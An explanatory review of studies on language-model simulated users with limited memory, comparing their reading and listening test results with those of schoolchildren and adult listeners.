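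Several attempts to weaken a model's memory for earlier words, for instance by giving more weight to recent ones, have brought its predictions closer to human reading times. But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that weakening memory made these predictions worse. Weakening memory in a way that seems human therefore doesn't guarantee more human behaviour. Oh and Linzen describe the existing evidence as preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts in which nobody controlled how much readers had to remember. They recommend experiments that vary the length of a list, its order and the amount of text before it appears again.

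As a direction for research, Oh and Linzen also suggest going back to recurrent neural networks, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a representation of fixed size. Such a network loses details as it reads, whereas in the Compactor a model that can see the whole text decides what to forget. A recurrent network might therefore forget more naturally, but Oh and Linzen have not tested this in a simulated user.

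### Strong memory and weak control

Language models don't surpass people at every ability psychologists associate with working memory. Using working memory well also requires ignoring distractions and changing course when circumstances change. De Langis and colleagues tested these abilities alongside memory in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, and later added some thinking models.

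The models' advantage was largest when they only had to repeat something. They repeated 50 digits in order almost perfectly, but their accuracy at reversing 15 digits ranged from 0% to 83%. People typically manage about seven digits forwards and five backwards, so the models were still well ahead. Their lead was smaller when they had to check sums while remembering numbers, and they were roughly level with people on the N-back test, which requires constant updating. The gap between a simulated user's memory and a person's may therefore be much wider for a list of prices than for a plan that changes throughout the conversation.

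The flanker task tests attention by asking participants to respond to the middle letter of a row and ignore the letters around it. When the surrounding letters pointed to the wrong response, people were right 93% to 96% of the time and the models 40% to 60%. Thinking models did far better. A version of Llama 3.1 8B improved from 47% to 91%, but it wrote hundreds of words or word fragments to solve a problem that people solve in half a second.

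The models had more trouble with a card-sorting test. Participants have to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 cards. Healthy adults get about 77% right. Given instructions like those people get, the original six models got between 12% and 32% right. Hints about strategy raised the best result to 52%, and models still scored below healthy adults when they used thinking.

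People and models also failed at this test in different ways. Slightly more than half of people's errors come from still following the old rule. The models made few errors of this kind, mostly because they never properly learned the old rule. If an assistant first quotes a refund of 54 dollars and later corrects it to 41, a person might go on expecting 54, while a simulated user with these weaknesses might remember both figures perfectly and still respond in a way that fits neither.

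These were small or older models, and newer ones may well do better, but Neuroscience News describes similar failures in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on the Stroop task, in which participants name the colour of a printed word and ignore its meaning. The models did badly on long lists of words. GPT-4o, for example, was 91% accurate on very short lists but only 15% on lists of 40. A developer who wants a simulated user to follow a changing conversation as people do may therefore have to improve some of the model's abilities while limiting its memory.

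## Simulated pupils compared with school reading records

Wang and colleagues compared language models with 50 adults, and in August 2026 Balog and Bakken compared them with 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren. The children, who were aged 8 to 11 and in grades 4 to 6, had given 71,789 answers to 750 questions about 156 short texts. A website offered them two random texts at a time, and they chose one, read it and answered questions about it. They finished an average of about seven texts in a 45-minute session.

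Of the 750 questions, 362 are multiple-choice, 344 are true-or-false, and 44 are checkbox questions, which earn credit only if the pupil ticks every correct option and no others. One multiple-choice question asks what colour of underwear to wear in Brazil on New Year's Eve to wish for love, with yellow, red and green as the options. Most of the questions require pupils to find information in the text, but 82 require them to combine facts from different places or think about the text as a whole.

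Balog and Bakken split the pupils by class into two halves of 40 classes each, because pupils with the same teacher may resemble each other. One half, with 1,198 pupils, served as the standard for the simulators. The other half showed how closely a second group of real pupils would match it. The two halves averaged 68.7% and 66.1%, so a simulator that comes within about three percentage points of the standard is as close as another group of children.

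### Telling a model to be a fifth-grader

For each pupil in the first half, Balog and Bakken created a simulated pupil that answered the same questions. In the persona prompt, they told the model to answer like a typical fifth-grader in Norway and warned that the student "may not always answer correctly". The text stayed in the context window.

All six models got nearly everything right, with averages from 95.6% for Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x22B to 98.5% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian lowered the averages of the two models tested this way by only 0.3 points. The more capable models were less realistic, since GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) describes such unrealistic accuracy as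 a recurring finding in research on simulated students.

Persona prompts don't always leave a model with near-perfect scores, however. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 multiple-choice questions from a national school test in the United States. They placed models and pupils on one scale using the Rasch model, in which the probability of a correct answer is

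e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

where θ is the ability of the person or model and b is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. Srivatsa and colleagues set the ability of the average pupil to zero, which is the 50th percentile.

In fourth-grade reading, Llama 3.1 70B scored at the 99.9th percentile with and without an instruction to act like an average fourth-grader. The instruction lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo from the 99.7th percentile to the 61.8th, much closer to the average pupil. But it lowered Qwen2.5 7B from the 98.2nd percentile to the 5.2nd, barely above random guessing. No combination of model and prompt matched average pupils in both subjects and all three grades. A developer who relies on a persona prompt therefore has to check each model against real pupils, and again for each new subject or age group.

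### How random guessing matched the spread of scores

Balog and Bakken also compared score distributions, using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose a teacher tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a real or a simulated pupil, and shows you only that pupil's score. The divergence is how much information, in bits, the score gives you about the coin toss. It is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions, because the score is then no clue at all. It is 1 if no score occurs in both groups, because the score then always reveals the answer. The formula is

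JSD = H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2

where P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average. H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how hard a score is to predict.

The divergence between the two halves of real pupils was only 0.006. For models with the persona prompt, it was between 0.634 and 0.773. Random guessing did better, at 0.518, although its average score of 37.8% was further from the pupils' average than any of the models' were. The following hypothetical classes show how this can happen:

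| Score | Real pupils | Model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 20% | 0% | 90% |
| 50–70% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| 70–90% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Above 90% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Divergence from real pupils | – | 0.76 | 0.46 |

The guessers overlap with the weaker pupils in two score bands, while the model overlaps only with the few best pupils. The divergence depends on this overlap and not on how far apart the scores are. If two groups share no scores, the divergence is 1 whether they are ten points apart or eighty. The Wasserstein distance that Wang and colleagues used would be larger for the groups eighty points apart.

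Guessers' scores also vary more. If a pupil answers n questions and gets each one right with probability p, luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Each pupil answered about 30 questions, so the standard deviation of scores is about nine points for guessers who average 37.8%, but only two points for a model that averages 98.5%. The guessers' better result comes from this wide spread, not from any resemblance between guessing and reading.

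### Answering from four statements or two

Balog and Bakken's alternative to the persona prompt is the Cognitively Bounded User Simulator. Like the Compactor, it makes a language model answer from notes:

1. The software shows the model the text and asks for at most C statements, each paraphrasing a single fact. The model must not answer any questions yet.
2. The software deletes the text from the context window.
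3. The model receives the statements and a question, and answers as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, using only the statements.

In single-pass reading, the model selects four statements before it is given any questions and uses the same four for every question, like a child who reads once and relies on memory. In question-guided scanning, it searches the text separately for each question and selects up to two relevant statements, like a child who goes back to look for each answer.

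To see how the limit causes mistakes, consider a hypothetical text about a school trip. It mentions that 17 pupils are going, that four adults are going with them, and that the boat holds 20 people. A true-or-false question states that everyone can cross in one trip. This is false, because 17 + 4 = 21, but a reader needs all three facts to work it out. A simulated pupil who scans the text can keep only two:

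| Facts kept | What the pupil can work out | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 17 pupils, room for 20 | Everyone seems to fit | 0% |
| 17 pupils, four adults | There are 21 people, but the boat could be any size | 50% |
| Four adults, room for 20 | The number of pupils could be anything | 50% |

If each pair is equally likely, the simulated pupil gets this question right one time in three. A single-pass reader can hold all three facts in memory but doesn't know that they will matter.

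As with the Compactor, the model can get around the limit by putting more into each note, for example by writing "Seventeen pupils and four adults are going" as one statement.

### Baddeley's episodic buffer

The design draws on a theory of working memory that the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974. Their model had a central executive, which directs attention, and two small stores, one for speech and one for images and locations. It could not easily explain why people who can repeat only five or six unrelated words can repeat a meaningful sentence of 16 words or more. Partly for this reason, Baddeley added a third store in *The episodic buffer* (2000). The buffer is small and temporary, and it combines information from the other stores and from long-term memory into a single episode.

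In Balog and Bakken's simulator, the language model acts as the central executive, and the statements are the buffer's contents. The limit of four statements comes from Cowan's estimate for adults. They chose two for scanning because people can focus on only a few items at once and a pupil needs at least two statements to combine facts from different parts of a text. Any match with the pupils is more convincing because Balog and Bakken did not adjust either number to fit the pupils' answers.

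It is less clear whether four is right for a ten-year-old. According to *Stuck on the Last*, many studies have found that working memory reaches adult capacity at age 10 or 11 or in mid-adolescence, but large studies of people of all ages put the peak at around 20.

Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, now treat the buffer as the current focus of attention, and their experiments suggest that it holds only one or two items. When they offered people a larger reward for remembering one item in a series, people remembered that item better and the others worse, and the total stayed the same. A simulated user that can hold only a limited number of statements can reproduce this trade-off, because keeping one fact means dropping another. If the trade-off also occurs in conversation, an assistant that stresses one fact could make the user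 forget something else.

Hitch and colleagues also found signs that remembered objects break up into separate features, such as colour and shape, when attention moves on. The simulator's statements are complete sentences, so they do not break up this way.

### Average scores and difficult questions

Both ways of reading brought the simulated pupils' average score closer to that of the real pupils, but single-pass reading brought it much closer. The table shows the gap in average score, in percentage points, and the item-level agreement, which is the correlation between simulated and real pupils' success rates on each question. For the other half of the real pupils, this correlation was 0.895.

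| Model | Gap, persona | Gap, scanning | Gap, single-pass | Agreement, persona | Agreement, scanning | Agreement, single-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 | 23.8 | 3.7 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.301 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 26.9 | 23.7 | 12.4 | 0.326 | 0.417 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1 | 22.6 | 9.6 | 0.315 | 0.415 | 0.355 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 27.1 | 12.9 | 0.255 | 0.397 | 0.224 |
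| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.5 | 23.8 | 3.1 | 0.290 | 0.454 | 0.304 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8 | 28.1 | 9.1 | 0.246 | 0.285 | 0.236 |

With single-pass reading, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came almost as close to the average as the other half of the pupils did. Scanning left Llama's average at about 92%, which is unsurprising because nearly nine in ten questions ask for information that is in the text, and a model that has seen the question can usually find it. Scanning fails mainly on questions that need more than two statements, which pupils may well find difficult too. A single-pass reader, by contrast, can miss an easy question because the answer was not among the four statements it kept.

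The small gap for single-pass reading also hides larger errors. Balog and Bakken sorted the questions into six groups by difficulty and averaged the size of the gap across the groups. For Llama, the average was 6.9 points, almost twice the overall gap of 3.7. The simulated pupils must have done too well on some groups and too badly on others, so the errors partly cancelled out.

Llama's single-pass average differed from the pupils' by 16.7 points on the 82 questions that require combining facts or reflecting on the text, compared with 2.0 points on the other questions. A limit on working memory should matter most when a reader has to combine facts, so a realistic limit ought to have worked best on these questions.

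No single memory limit was best on both measures. When Balog and Bakken varied the number of statements a simulated pupil could hold from two to twelve in single-pass reading, smaller limits gave more realistic scores, while larger ones gave similar or better item-level agreement. Scanning worked best on both measures with a limit of one statement, although a pupil who holds only one statement cannot combine two. Almost every setting improved on the persona prompt, so the benefit does not depend on setting the limit at exactly four. These results come from single runs on two models.

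### Why guessers find the same questions hard

Random guessing had an item-level agreement of 0.409, higher than any model achieved with the persona prompt or single-pass reading and only a little below the best result for scanning. Random guessing uses no information from the texts, so its agreement probably comes from the format of the questions.

A guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right. The rate for multiple-choice questions must be about 30% for the overall average to be 37.8%. A checkbox question with four options has 16 possible combinations of ticks and only one is correct, so a guesser succeeds about 6% of the time. Pupils also found the checkbox questions hard, typically getting about 20% of them right, compared with 70–80% for each of the other formats.

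Requiring every tick to be correct makes a question hard even for people who know part of the answer. *Knowledge Gaps in Evidence-Based Extravasation Management* reports a survey of surgeons in Türkiye that included a question on the four features of a certain grade of injury from a leaking drip. No feature was recognised by more than 59% of the surgeons, and only 13.9% gave the complete answer. If the surgeons had recognised each feature independently of the others, at most about 12% (0.59⁴) would have given the complete answer.

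A rough calculation shows how much agreement the format could produce. Suppose pupils average 20% on the checkbox questions and 72% on both other formats, which fits their overall average. Suppose also that their success rates on individual questions within a format have a standard deviation of 15 points. About 48 simulated pupils guess at each question, which adds a little noise. The expected correlation is the covariance of the two sets of success rates divided by the product of their standard deviations:

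0.0097 / (0.142 × 0.193) ≈ 0.35

With a standard deviation of 12 points within each format, the expected correlation is 0.40. Under these assumptions, it would be zero without the 44 checkbox questions, because pupils find the other two formats about equally hard. The 12 and 15 points are guesses, and Balog and Bakken do not report agreement separately for each format, but format could plausibly explain nearly all of the 0.409.

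The simulated pupils answered the same checkbox questions, so the format may also explain part of their agreement. Rank correlation is a useful check because it depends only on the order of the questions from easy to hard, so a few very difficult ones affect it less. By this measure, random guessing scored 0.319 and the best scanning simulator 0.314, while the other half of the pupils scored 0.845. Two single-pass simulators, Mixtral (0.370) and GPT-4o-mini (0.328), did slightly better than guessing.

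The evidence for scanning is better on the 82 harder questions, only three of which have checkboxes. On these questions, item-level agreement rose from 0.279 to 0.556 for Llama and from 0.405 to 0.594 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Question format is less likely to explain these increases, although a comparison with random guessing on the same questions would make this clearer.

Simulators have predicted difficulty much better in mathematics. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found correlations between simulated and real difficulty of 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Most models that were weaker at mathematics simulated students better than the stronger models did. But the simulated students did not reliably choose the same wrong answers as real students. A simulated user may therefore help a developer find a difficult explanation without showing how people will misunderstand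 it.

### Tests of simpler explanations

Balog and Bakken used three controls to find out why their simulator worked. They ran them on Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite:

- **Low-ability persona:** the prompt describes a below-average reader who gets about two out of three questions right. The text stays in the context window.
- **Flipped answers:** the software takes the answers from the ordinary persona prompt and randomly makes correct ones wrong until the average matches the pupils'. For Llama, this means changing about 29% of the correct answers.
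- **Random choice of statements:** the model writes twelve statements in single-pass reading, and the software keeps four of them at random.

The table shows the gap in average score in percentage points, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the rank correlation for question difficulty.

| Method | Llama: gap | Llama: divergence | Llama: rank correlation | Gemini: gap | Gemini: divergence | Gemini: rank correlation |
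|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 27.9 | 0.679 | 0.179 | 28.5 | 0.713 | 0.220 |
| Low-ability persona | 27.7 | 0.661 | 0.210 | 7.3 | 0.106 | 0.320 |
| Flipped answers | 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Random choice of statements | 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.266 | 3.0 | 0.100 | 0.260 |
| Single-pass reading | 3.7 | 0.093 | 0.297 | 3.1 | 0.086 | 0.295 |
| Scanning | 23.8 | 0.475 | 0.304 | 23.8 | 0.470 | 0.298 |

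The description of a weak reader had almost no effect on Llama. Gemini followed it, and its rank correlation was slightly higher than with either method of reading from notes. This control shows that prompting is unreliable, but it doesn't show that a memory limit is always better. The prompt did have an advantage, because Balog and Bakken had to know roughly how well the pupils did to write it.

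Flipping answers at random produced the right average but almost no rank correlation, so simulated pupils can have a realistic average without finding the same questions difficult as real pupils do. The ordinary correlation fell much less, from 0.241 to 0.216 for Llama. A likely reason is that the questions the model had already failed still stood out from the rest.

Yet flipped answers matched the spread of pupils' scores almost as well as single-pass reading did. When each pupil answers 30 questions and the average score is 68.7%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about eight points. So any method that lowers the average to the right level will produce a fairly realistic spread, even if every simulated pupil has the same ability. The improvement from 0.679 to 0.093 is therefore weak evidence that the memory limit is realistic.

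The remaining difference from the real pupils, whose two halves were only 0.006 apart, probably arose because the simulated pupils all had the same limit, with no stronger or weaker readers among them. They differed only in the texts they received and the randomness of the model's output. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* suggests one way to add variety, which is to base several personas on patterns in real students' answers.

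Keeping four statements at random worked about as well as letting the model choose the four most important. Balog and Bakken conclude that the number of statements the simulator keeps matters more than which ones, and Leong and colleagues later found the same with adult listeners. But the four random statements came from twelve that the model had already picked as important, so the control does not test a pupil who remembers only trivial details.

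Balog and Bakken write that their evidence supports restricting how much information a simulator can use, but not the stronger claim that their simulator reads and remembers as a child does. The school records contain only right and wrong answers, so no one can tell from them whether a child forgot a sentence or never read it.

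## A listening experiment on repetition and competing information

The school records show which questions children got wrong, but not whether a better-written text would have helped them. Testing that requires changing the message while keeping the facts the same. In an experiment from October 2026, Leong and colleagues wrote four versions of short passages about invented things, played them to 201 adults and gave the transcripts to 27 language models. The changes raised and lowered the scores of some memory-limited simulators about as much as they did people's, but none had difficulty with the same questions as people.

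### Four descriptions of one fruit

The passages described a fruit, a fabric, a martial art and an astronomical object. All four were inventions, so neither people nor models could know anything about them beforehand. The fruit is the Mirelon, and every version of its passage contains the same five facts:

- Its skin is indigo-black with a white powdery bloom.
- Its flesh is yellow because of a pigment called nivellin.
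- Its botanical name is Thyrsocarpus niveus.
- It stops ripening once someone picks it.
- It grows between 900 and 4,000 feet above sea level.

The versions differ in what comes with these facts. The lengths in the table are averages over the four topics.

| Version | What listeners heard | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said once | The facts, then two or three sentences of filler | 128 | 48 |
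| Restated once | Each fact, followed at once by a restatement | 134 | 55 |
| Restated twice | Each fact, followed at once by two restatements | 194 | 77 |
| Competing passage | The facts, then a paragraph about something similar | 198 | 76 |

In the competing passage, listeners first hear the five facts about the Mirelon. They then hear about the Quessaro, a fruit with a rust-orange rind, greenish-white flesh, a pigment called ossalin and its own botanical name.

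Each person heard four passages, one on each topic and one in each version. A synthetic voice read slowly and stressed the key facts, and listeners could not pause or replay it. After each passage they answered five written questions about it. One asks which of these statements are true of the Mirelon's flesh:

1. It is a deep golden-yellow.
2. Its colour comes from nivellin.
3. It is a pale violet.
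4. Its colour comes from thornellin.
5. None of the above.

The first two are true, and an answer is correct only if the person ticks both and nothing else. Each of the four statements can be ticked or left blank, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible answers, including "None of the above" for leaving all four blank. Random ticking therefore succeeds 1 time in 16, or about 6%. Someone who assumes that the flesh has one of the two colours and one of the two pigments has only four answers to choose from, and so has a better chance of guessing correctly.

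### Why a second fruit should hurt

A restatement should help because it gives listeners another chance to store a fact they missed. Retroactive interference is the harm that later material does to earlier memories. *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* traces its first demonstration to the psychologists Müller and Pilzecker, who found that people remembered material less well if they studied something else afterwards.

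Psychologists have two main explanations for how interference causes forgetting. The first is that similar memories compete when a person tries to recall one of them. Someone who learns the word pair "knee–bone" and then "knee–bend" has two possible answers when asked what first went with "knee". The second is that any mental effort soon after learning can damage the new memory. Wixted (2004), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, argues that new memories need time to become stable, and that even unrelated mental activity disrupts them before then. In a 1924 experiment that Wixted cites, people remembered more nonsense syllables after sleeping than after staying awake.

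*Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* (Cox, Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people learned a list of adjectives and then either rested or learned something else for the same length of time. The more the new material resembled the adjectives, the more adjectives people forgot.

The Quessaro paragraph competes with the Mirelon's facts and also takes listeners more effort, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The competing passage also lasts 28 seconds longer than the version that says everything once. The version with two restatements is just as long, but it repeats the facts, so it isn't a clean comparison. A paragraph of the same length about an unrelated subject would show how much of the harm comes from similarity.

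### What listeners remembered

Listeners answered 46.7% of the questions exactly right. Compared with the version that said everything once, a single restatement raised accuracy by 10.6 points and the competing passage lowered it by 5.2 points. Restatement mostly helped people recognise true statements; they ticked 73% of them, up from 63%. The competing passage made people accept more false statements, raising the share they ticked from 10.9% to 14.4%.

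Repetition alone may not account for the whole gain. Leong and colleagues acknowledge that the filler in the version without restatements may have taken up room in memory. Some of the restatements also add information, such as that Mirelons grow only in highland areas, which may be easier to remember than an elevation range in feet. An assistant that only repeated the figures might not help a customer as much.

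Every restatement came directly after the fact it repeated. In Landauer's memory model, two copies stored close together add little in the long run, so spacing out the restatements might have helped more. Leong and colleagues tried this in a pilot, but participants found the frequent changes of subject confusing. An assistant that keeps returning to earlier points could confuse its users in the same way.

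The number of true statements in a question made a large difference:

| True statements | Questions | Exactly right | Only missed something true | Chose something wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 35.7% | – | 64.3% |
| 1 | 5 | 66.9% | – | 33.1% |
| 2 | 11 | 42.4% | 39.3% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 26.4% | 62.2% | 11.4% |

When the rows are weighted by the number of questions, 25% of answers left out something true but included nothing wrong, and 29% included something wrong, so both kinds of mistake were common. The 29% appears to include answers where people wrongly ticked "None of the above", because the percentages in each row add up to 100.

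### Twenty-seven models compared with listeners

Each model took the same test in several ways. In some runs it had the whole transcript and one of four prompts, three of them based on prompts by Wang and colleagues. In the others it had to answer from what it had kept: a summary of up to 60 words, four notes in the Compactor, or four facts in Balog and Bakken's Cognitively Bounded User Simulator. Leong and colleagues limited each Compactor note to one sentence of at most 15 words to stop models from packing too much into it.

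They compared the models with people at three levels, each stricter than the one before.

With the transcript in the context window, the models were generally far more accurate than people, whichever prompt they received. Fourteen combinations of model and settings answered every question correctly. Each method that removed the transcript could match people's accuracy of 46.7% with some models. This is a fairly easy standard to meet, though, because Leong and colleagues also varied the size of the memory for 12 of the models, for instance from two notes to six. With so many combinations, some were likely to come close.

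Restatement barely helped models that had the whole transcript, since they could still refer to a fact stated only once, and the competing passage barely hurt them. Memory-limited simulators responded to the changes, but they usually lost more than people did when the Quessaro appeared.

A simulator that keeps a fixed number of notes can exaggerate interference. Suppose it keeps four facts at random. If the passage contains only the Mirelon's five facts, each has an 80% chance of being kept. If the passage adds five facts about the Quessaro, the chance drops to 40%, because the second fruit takes up half of the space on average. People's accuracy fell by only about five points.

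Leong and colleagues calculated how well each simulator's success rates on the 20 questions correlated with people's. To estimate how high this correlation could reasonably go, they repeatedly split the listeners into two random halves and correlated the halves' success rates, which typically gave 0.94. People mostly struggled with the same questions whether they had heard the facts once or twice, with a correlation of 0.88.

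No simulator came close to the correlation of 0.94. One of the best results was 0.58, for Alibaba's small Qwen3 4B with a random selection of facts. With only 20 questions, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, and picking the best of many results inflates the figure. But the gap to 0.94 is too wide to be due to chance.

Restricting memory often made agreement worse. For at least 21 of the 27 models, a prompt with the full transcript gave better item-level agreement than the Compactor did. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, for example, scored 0.39 with a prompt and 0.05 with the Compactor. The prompted models made few mistakes, and these tended to be on questions that people also found hard. The Compactor added many more mistakes, mostly on questions that people did not find especially difficult. A developer who wants to know which parts of an explanation people will find hard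 may therefore learn more from a model given the full transcript than from one with restricted memory.

### Forgetting at random

Leong and colleagues also tested the version of Balog and Bakken's simulator that keeps four of twelve facts at random. It matched people's overall accuracy, their gain from restatement and their loss from the competing passage. It reproduced the gain and the loss better than most of the methods in which the model selected what to keep.

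Random selection can produce a gain from restatement because repeated facts may get more than one entry. Suppose one of the twelve entries says that the Mirelon's flesh is yellow. It survives with a probability of 4/12, or 33%. If the restatement leads the model to write a second entry about the colour, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − C(10, 4) / C(12, 4) = 1 − 210/495 ≈ 58%

Repetition helps here for the same reason as in Landauer's model. The instructions called for distinct facts, but some restatements add a detail that a model could record as a separate fact, such as the plum-like look of the Mirelon's skin.

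Random forgetting can pass the first two tests, so passing them is weak evidence that a simulator remembers as people do. A simulator that forgets at random may still be enough for a developer who only needs to know whether a summary at the end of a call will help, provided its responses match people's in that setting too. But the developer couldn't use it to decide which fact to put in the summary, because it is as likely to lose an easy fact as a hard one. That is probably why item-level agreement with random selection was close to zero or negative for most of the larger models.

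### False memories, guesses and missing notes

Leong and colleagues summarise the difference in mistakes as models forgetting and people misremembering. Except for the smallest, the memory-limited models rarely accepted false statements. Instead, they failed to tick true ones or chose "None of the above" when a true statement was on the list. The competing passage made the typical model recognise fewer of the Mirelon's features but, unlike with people, did not make it accept more false ones.

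The simulated users' notes probably explain the difference. If a simulated user has no note about the pigment, nothing connects "thornellin" to the Mirelon, and the model leaves the box empty. A person may remember that the name ended in "-ellin" and pick the wrong one. Listening probably made this harder and may account for some of the difference, because people heard unfamiliar names and then had to recognise them in writing, while the models worked from a transcript throughout.

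People may also have been guessing. Suppose they accepted each false statement with a probability of 14.4%, the rate after the competing passage. On a question with four false statements, they would then choose at least one of them

1 − (1 − 0.144)⁴ ≈ 46%

of the time. The actual figure, averaged over all versions, was 64%. The false statements in these three questions may have been unusually tempting, but people may also expect a question to have an answer and pick the most plausible one when nothing looks familiar. The test did not ask how sure they were. The difference matters for a simulated user, because a customer who guesses in a test might simply ask the assistant in a conversation, while a customer with a false memory would see no need to.

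Older recall experiments also suggest that mix-ups are not the main effect of interference. Cox and colleagues describe research in which people who had learned two lists rarely gave a word from the wrong list. These errors accounted for only a small part of what they lost through interference.

Language models can also accept false statements, though under different conditions. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of facts, then asked about true statements and false ones that combined parts of different facts. As more facts shared elements, the models still recognised nearly all the true statements but accepted many more of the false ones. The models had the whole list in their context window, so missing information didn't cause their mistakes.

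Leong and colleagues' questions gave listeners little opportunity for this kind of confusion. They based the false options on details that no passage had mentioned, so no option attributed ossalin, the Quessaro's pigment, to the Mirelon. A few false options did resemble facts about the Quessaro. In one, the Mirelon continues ripening after harvest and grows below 500 feet, and listeners had heard that the Quessaro softens in storage and comes from lowland valleys. Using the Quessaro's actual details in false options about the Mirelon would test directly whether people and simulators swap facts between the two fruits.

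### Why smaller models agreed more with people

Item-level agreement was highest for models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Much smaller and much larger models did worse. The table shows the correlations for some of the models:

| Model | Compactor | Four chosen facts | Four random facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −0.34 | −0.46 | −0.44 |
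| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.10 |

The small models accepted false statements more often, which made their mistakes look more like people's, but that does not mean they have human-like memories. They may misread the passage, take poor notes or misunderstand the question, and may do so more often with facts that people also find hard. Habitually ticking a single box would also produce some agreement with people's results, because people did best on questions with one true statement.

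Other research on model size is mixed. Weaker models also came closer to people in *Take Out Your Calculators* and in the research on reading times that Oh and Linzen review. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well more than 20 models could estimate the difficulty of exam questions. Estimates from the small, old Llama 2 7B had an average rank correlation of only 0.04 with the real difficulty, but GPT-5 (0.34) did worse than the older GPT-4.1 (0.44). The models agreed more with one another than with students, so asking several of them would not necessarily correct the error.

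Smaller models may also be worse at staying in character. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied conversations in which teachers practised with simulated pupils, and collected moments when a pupil showed knowledge it wasn't supposed to have. When they recreated these moments with five model configurations, the more capable models generally slipped less often. Slips were also more common in full conversations than in answers to single questions, so we should be cautious about choosing a model based only on single-question tests.

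A developer could use a small model to determine what a simulated user remembers and a larger one to write what the user says. Leong and colleagues used the same model for both memory and answers, so their experiment doesn't show how well this division would work.

### Tests after a day, and conversations

Everyone in the experiment answered questions immediately after listening, but interference can change a lot overnight. Cox and colleagues gave people two lists of word pairs, in which some pairs in the second list shared their first word with a pair in the first, as in "knee–bone" and "knee–bend". On an immediate test, the second list made the first harder to recall. After a day, this effect had disappeared, but people trying to recall the second list were more likely to give words from the first than they had been on the immediate test.

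If conversations work the same way, a customer who hears that a refund is $54 and then hears it corrected to $41 may be more likely to say $54 the next day than right after the call. People in Cox and colleagues' experiments did better when they also remembered that the word had changed. It might therefore help for an assistant to mention both figures and say that the second replaces the first, although this extrapolates from word pairs.

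The order of information may affect simulated users differently from people. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models tested, earlier material interfered with memory for later material more than the reverse. Human experiments with word pairs usually show the opposite. Leong and colleagues always put the competing facts second, so a simulator that matches people in their experiment could fail to match them when an assistant describes the alternative first.

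The listeners also had little in common with someone who needs an assistant's help. They had no use for facts about Mirelons, couldn't ask a question and had agreed not to take notes. They were adults in the United States, and Leong and colleagues excluded 40 of the 241 who finished for failing an attention check. A customer with money at stake might listen more carefully to the amount of a refund and less carefully to everything else.

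### What an assistant could learn from these mistakes

Leong and colleagues did not train an assistant, so any consequences for training are inferred. Suppose an assistant can describe one insurance policy or two. If a simulated user forgets half of what it heard about the first policy as soon as the second appears, training will reward the assistant more for describing only one. Real customers would forget much less after hearing about both, and they may need the comparison to choose well. In Demberg and colleagues' experiment, callers booked better flights with the system that explained the trade-offs between options.

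The second consequence concerns false beliefs. A simulated user that has forgotten a restocking fee can say so, and the assistant can repeat the amount. But a customer who remembers 15 dollars as 50 may turn down a good offer without asking. The assistant would discover the mistake only by checking, for example by asking the customer to repeat the amount. If simulated users never misremember, such checks earn no reward in training, and an assistant that loses points for every extra message will learn to leave them out. The assistant would inherit the simulated user's fault, as Lin and Tomlin warned in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*.

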